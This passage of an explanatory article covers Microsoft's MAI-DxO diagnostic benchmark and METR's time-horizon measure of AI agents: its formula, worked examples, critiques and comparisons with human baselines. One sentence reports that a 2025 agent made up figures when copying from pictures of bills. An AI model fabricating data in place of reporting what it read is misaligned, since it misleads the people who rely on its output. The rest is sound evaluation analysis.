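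The gap was smaller on the emergency cases, at 33 points. According to the Chinese technology news report *微软推出AI医疗诊断系统* (IT之家, 2026), these cases came from MIMIC-IV-ED, a database of visits to US emergency departments. They are probably a better guide to everyday practice, since generalists regularly see such patients but seldom see the rare diseases in the journal's cases.

Giving the doctors references doesn't resolve the objection that none of them were specialists. In a hospital, specialists or a team would normally handle cases as difficult as the journal's, but the study compared generalists with a system that imitates a panel. The comparison supports the claim that MAI-DxO is better at these exercises than a generalist with a textbook and a search engine, but it doesn't show that the system is better than the people who would normally make the diagnosis.

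IT之家 reports that much of the improvement in the system's accuracy came from stronger underlying models, with OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 giving the best results, and that Microsoft's panel of agents added to it.

Microsoft measured efficiency by the estimated cost of diagnosis. IT之家 reports that the system's cost was a third to a half of the doctors', so its higher accuracy did not come from ordering more tests. The comparison was a simulation, however, and EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) notes that it did not establish what would happen to patients. Microsoft has arranged a study with Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston in which doctors will be able to examine the patient and call a specialist.

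## Does human time predict how hard a task is for an agent?

A task that takes people little time can be hard for an agent. Copying figures from pictures of bills is easy for a person, for example, but one of the 2025 agents made the figures up. METR's time horizon nevertheless rates each task's difficulty by how long it takes people. This works well on average for METR's software tasks, but human time is a much poorer guide to difficulty in several other kinds of work.

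### How METR calculates a time horizon

The calculation has four steps:

1. METR times people on each task and averages the successful times. This gives the task's length.
2. It runs the agent several times on each task and counts every run as a success or a failure.
3. It fits a curve relating the agent's chance of success to the logarithm of the task's length.
4. It finds the length at which the curve crosses 50%. That length is the agent's 50% time horizon.

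Kwa and colleagues use this formula for the curve:

p = σ(β(log h − log t))

Here *p* is the agent's predicted chance of completing a task, *t* is the task's length in human time, and *h* is the agent's 50% time horizon. The slope, *β*, sets how quickly *p* falls as tasks get longer. The logistic function, σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*x*)), turns any number into a probability. Given *t* for each task, METR finds the *h* and *β* that best fit the agent's successes and failures. It gives each task in a large family of similar tasks less weight, so that many versions of one puzzle don't dominate the result.

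Suppose an agent has a horizon of 60 minutes and a slope of 1, using natural logarithms. For a four-hour task, log 60 − log 240 is −1.386, and σ(−1.386) = 1/(1 + 4), or 20%. For a one-hour task the difference is zero and the prediction is 50%, whatever the slope. A second agent with the same horizon but a slope of 0.5 would do worse on short tasks and better on long ones:

| Task length for people | Predicted success, slope of 1 | Predicted success, slope of 0.5 |
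|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 98% | 89% |
| 15 minutes | 80% | 67% |
| 1 hour | 50% | 50% |
| 4 hours | 20% | 33% |
| 16 hours | 6% | 20% |

METR also reports an 80% time horizon, which equals *h* × (1/4)^(1/*β*). It is 15 minutes for the first agent and under four minutes for the second, so two agents with the same 50% horizon can differ widely in reliability. Kwa and colleagues found that agents' 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than their 50% horizons.

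For many jobs, an 80% success rate is still too low. By the same formula, the first agent would have a 99% horizon of 36 seconds. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons because measuring them would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken ones could ruin the result. If 2% of the tasks were impossible, even a perfect agent would score 98%.

### What the horizon leaves out

A time horizon measures an agent's accuracy, using human time as the scale of difficulty. The formula leaves out the agent's own time, so an agent that takes ten minutes to finish a task that takes people two hours gets the same credit as one that needs all night, provided that both stay within the evaluation's limits. A two-hour horizon therefore doesn't mean that the agent works for two hours, and it can't show whether the agent is faster than a person.

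What counts as one task also matters. METR's typical long task resembles debugging a complicated system, where each fix reveals a new problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier ones. METR doesn't count 1,000 separate one-hour math problems as a 1,000-hour task, because 1,000 people or copies of an agent could do them at the same time.

### The evidence from software tasks

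Kwa and colleagues averaged each task's success rate over all the models they tested, from 2019's GPT-2 to models from early 2025, and compared these averages with the logarithm of human time. Human time was a strong predictor for a single measurement taken from people. It accounted for about four fifths of the variation in average success (R² of about 0.8).

The wide range of task lengths, from about a second to 30 hours, helps explain the good fit, though. One would expect agents to find picking out a file easier than a day of programming. Kwa and colleagues also found a jump in success between tasks under a minute and longer ones, which came from a different collection. A good fit over the whole range doesn't guarantee that a 20-minute task is harder for an agent than a five-minute one.

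In its formula, METR assumes that a task's difficulty rises in a straight line with the logarithm of human time. Nguyen and Fithian tested this in October 2026 with METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 models. They allowed the relationship to curve, and estimated each task's difficulty from how the models performed on it. Difficulty rose roughly as METR assumes over most of the range, but hardly at all for tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes.

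In that stretch, human time only weakly predicts how hard a task is for an agent. An agent whose horizon grows from 3 minutes to 30 has therefore improved much less than one whose horizon grows from 30 minutes to five hours, although both increases are tenfold. The bent curve also better predicted success on tasks left out of the fitting, with most of the improvement coming for agents with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. METR's current agents are well past that stretch, so the correction matters less for them than for the history of the trend.

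Nguyen and Fithian also calculated an ability score for each model that does not represent human time. After rescaling, these scores were almost identical to METR's published horizons, and closer to them than the horizons from Nguyen and Fithian's improved method were. So METR's chart seems to rank the models' software ability well, even where its labels in minutes and hours are doubtful.

Human time predicts an agent's average success rate much better than its success on individual tasks, because something about each task besides its length determines whether a given agent can do it. An agent that succeeds half the time on tasks of a certain length tends to succeed on every run of a given task or fail on every run. If only human time mattered, it should have a mix of successes and failures on each task. Nguyen and Fithian found that 83% of the sets of repeated runs had the same result throughout,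 compared with about 60% expected under METR's type of model with independent runs.

Part of that may be due to what Kwa and colleagues call messiness. They checked the longer tasks for 16 features of real work, such as limited resources or surroundings that change while the agent works. Among tasks of similar length, agents did worse on the messier ones. They improved at about the same rate on more and less messy tasks, so messiness seems to shorten an agent's time horizon without slowing the horizon's growth.

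### Easy for people, hard for agents

*OSWorld 2.0* compares how hard its 108 long desktop tasks are for people and for agents. It rates a task as easy for people if a skilled user should need less than 30 minutes, and hard if they should need more than two hours. It rates a task as easy for agents if the average partial score of five models is above 0.7, and hard if it is below 0.3.

Long tasks were usually hard for agents too. Of the tasks hard for people, 76.3% were hard for agents, compared with 57.4% of those in the middle group. But only 11.1% of the tasks easy for people were easy for agents, and 44.4% were hard. Some of these short tasks require quick reactions, such as closing the drifting advertisement in the travel-booking task. Others require looking at an edited picture or video and judging whether it came out right.

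The 11.1% may represent only one task, since the published percentages fit a split of 9 easy, 61 medium and 38 hard tasks. The human times are annotators' estimates, and a different cutoff for "easy" could change the figures considerably. The examples are more convincing than the percentage because the causes of the failures are clear.

Human time still predicted difficulty to some extent here. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 fully completed 20% to 24% of the tasks that should take people less than 45 minutes. No model in the comparison completed more than 10% of the tasks that should take 137 to 163 minutes, and none completed any longer task. Agents also took more steps on tasks that take people longer. *OSWorld 2.0* concludes that the time-horizon findings carry over only partially to computer use, which seems about right.

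The agents' low success rates are a bigger problem than the slope. These agents were below 50% even on the shortest group of tasks, so any 50% horizon on this benchmark would be less than 45 minutes. In March 2026, METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6, which predates Opus 4.7, had a horizon of about 12 hours on software tasks. The two figures aren't fully comparable, because *OSWorld 2.0* requires an agent to meet every checkpoint, but a gap that large suggests that a horizon measured on one kind of work can't be applied to another.

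### Horizons in other kinds of work

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?*, published in July 2025, had found a similar gap a year earlier. It estimated horizons on nine existing benchmarks from scores that others had reported.

Horizons were roughly 50 to 200 minutes or more for science questions, math contests, competitive programming and METR's own software tasks, and they doubled every two to six months. Horizons for operating websites and desktop programs were 40 to 100 times shorter, a few minutes at most, but grew at a similar rate. The horizon for Tesla's self-driving software grew much more slowly, doubling about every 20 months.

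These estimates are rough. For some benchmarks, METR had only one overall score per model, which isn't enough to determine both the horizon and the slope, so METR assumed the average slope from its software tasks. That assumption is risky for computer use, where nobody had shown that the slope was similar.

METR also adjusted the OSWorld human times for failures by dividing them by the students' 72.36% success rate, so a two-minute task counted as about 2.8 minutes. The inverse efficiency score is calculated the same way.

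The computer-use figures are now far out of date, since agents have overtaken the students on OSWorld's short tasks. The differences between fields will probably last longer. METR expects time horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude.

A horizon makes little sense in some fields. METR left a benchmark out of its main analysis if, for most models, doubling the task's length raised the odds of failure by less than 28%. One such benchmark asks questions about videos. Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 81.7% of questions correctly for videos under two minutes and 67.4% for videos of 30 to 60 minutes. Extending that trend would give a horizon of more than 1,000 minutes, but this would mostly reflect how little a video's length affects accuracy.

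Video length is an imperfect measure of human time, because a person can skip to the relevant scene. METR therefore also tested GPT-4o mini on 3,000 questions for which annotators had marked the parts of the video needed for the answer. The length of those parts had little or no effect on its accuracy either. On a benchmark of freelance programming jobs, where price can stand in for human time, what a job paid didn't significantly predict whether OpenAI's o1 could do it.

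METR's likely explanation is that human time predicts difficulty when longer tasks contain more steps that all have to go right. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time, with no chance to correct mistakes, would complete about half of all 69-step tasks and about a quarter of tasks with twice as many steps. A question about a long film may depend on only two or three scenes, so its difficulty need not increase with the film's length.

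Human time may also be a poor predictor of AI success across a wider range of work. Nguyen and Fithian report that Mertens and colleagues (2026) found this on a broad set of economically relevant tasks.

### Running out of long tasks

Even for software, the scale becomes unreliable for the longest tasks. METR's enlarged task set of January 2026, Time Horizon 1.1, has 31 tasks rated at eight hours or more, up from 14, but only five of them have measured human times, down from six. An agent's horizon in this range therefore depends mostly on estimated human times.

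The extra tasks narrowed the uncertainty. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 320 minutes, with a 95% interval from 170 to 729, whereas the upper limit on the old set was 1,268. The extra tasks also changed the estimates. GPT-5's horizon rose by 55%, to 214 minutes, while that of a GPT-4 version from November 2023 fell by 57%, to 3.6 minutes. As a result, the doubling time since 2023 dropped from 165 days to 131. METR thinks the new tasks come from a slightly different range of difficulty, so the estimates depend partly on which tasks were selected.

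METR's March 2026 analysis shows that a long horizon estimate can be sensitive to results on short tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours. When the analyst changed the data so that the model succeeded on every task under 15 minutes, the estimate fell to nine hours, even though the change could only improve the model's record.

This happens because the formula gives a strong model almost no chance of failing a very easy task, so even a few such failures flatten the fitted curve. A flatter curve falls to 50% at a longer task length, and with no tasks over 30 hours, there is little data on long tasks to correct this. Without the easy failures, the curve became steeper, so the 50% horizon shrank and the 80% horizon almost doubled, to more than two hours.

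A handful of tasks can have a similar effect. About 15% of the tasks are public, and removing them cut Opus 4.6's horizon to 7 hours 11 minutes. Nearly all of that drop came from removing the RE-Bench tasks, on which the model had improved sharply over its predecessor. Anthropic said it had not trained on the public tasks. Correcting for errors in the human times might lower the 12 hours by another 25% to 40%, though the analyst considered this adjustment very uncertain. Most of these alternative estimates fall within the published interval, mainly because it is so wide.

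METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) had already described the new set as nearly saturated, meaning it had too few tasks left that the best agents couldn't do. In May, when METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, it posted a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

METR's November 2026 update included longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) later relayed a report by The Information, a technology news site, that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a work week. The length of tasks leading models can complete was doubling about every 3.6 months. Because the longest human times are estimates, "a work week" is better read as an order of magnitude than as 40 hours.

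The update also included work that requires judgment. According to Newsroom America, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. So a model can finish a week-long programming task and still fail at one a person might do in an afternoon, if no program can check the answer. Kinniment and colleagues say in the update's full title that the relevant capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

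### Why do people have a horizon of only 1.5 hours?

If tasks are measured by how long they take people, one would expect people to do well on that scale. Kwa and colleagues expected METR's baseliners to have a time horizon of around eight hours, the longest time METR paid them for, rather than the 1.5 hours mentioned earlier.

Part of the explanation is that METR bases a task's length only on the people who succeeded, so a task can be rated at four hours even if most people who tried it failed. Kwa and colleagues blame some of the failures on a lack of expertise, as well as on the pay scheme and boredom. They warn against comparing the human horizon directly with an agent's because many of the failures had causes that don't apply to a model.

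A proposal posted on an online forum in early 2026 would use the human success rates anyway, to find the task length up to which an agent is more reliable than the people METR tested. By METR's fitted curve, only about 22% of people would complete a 16-hour task.

The alternative horizon is the length at which the agent's curve crosses the human one. With *A* for the agent and *P* for people, it is the value of *t* that satisfies:

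log t = (β_A log h_A − β_P log h_P) / (β_A − β_P)

GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of 137 minutes and a crossing point of 269 minutes. It was more reliable than METR's baseliners on tasks of up to about four and a half hours and less reliable on longer ones, because people's success rate fell more slowly as tasks got longer. Agents' crossing points had doubled every 1.9 months, compared with every seven months for their 50% horizons over the same period.

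Claude Opus 4.5 then had a horizon of 444 billion minutes, or more than 800,000 years. The formula divides by the difference between the model's slope and the human slope, which was almost zero because the slopes were 0.40 and 0.38 per doubling of task length. The sensible reading is that the model was ahead of the recorded baseliners at every length METR had tested, and that the two curves were too close to parallel for their crossing point to be meaningful.

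This lead depends entirely on how hard the people tried. The proposal includes a check in which half of them, rather than 22%, would complete a 16-hour task if they had better incentives. The fitted curves then give approximately these success rates:

| Task length | People as recorded | People with better incentives (assumed) | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 57% | 74% | 71% |
| 4 hours | 38% | 63% | 53% |
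| 8 hours | 29% | 56% | 43% |
| 16 hours | 22% | 50% | 33% |

The model's horizon falls from 444 billion minutes to 35.9 minutes when it is measured against the more persistent people. That is slightly below the 39.4 minutes of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an older model that had been far behind it. Nobody knows which human baseline is closer to the truth, since METR hasn't retested the same tasks with better-paid people.

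The projected date at which agents match people at every length moved much less, from about the middle of 2026 to the end of the year. That stability offers limited reassurance, because the projection uses a hyperbola, a curve that rises to infinity at a particular date. It therefore assumes that agents will catch up and only estimates when. The fit also uses few models, and its result depends on which early ones are included.

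The question in the forum proposal is the more natural one for anyone who wants to know whether an agent does better than people, but METR's baseline data are poorly suited to answering it. METR's 50% horizon needs human times only from those who succeeded, so it is less affected by people who gave up, but it doesn't show whether people would have succeeded more often than the agent.
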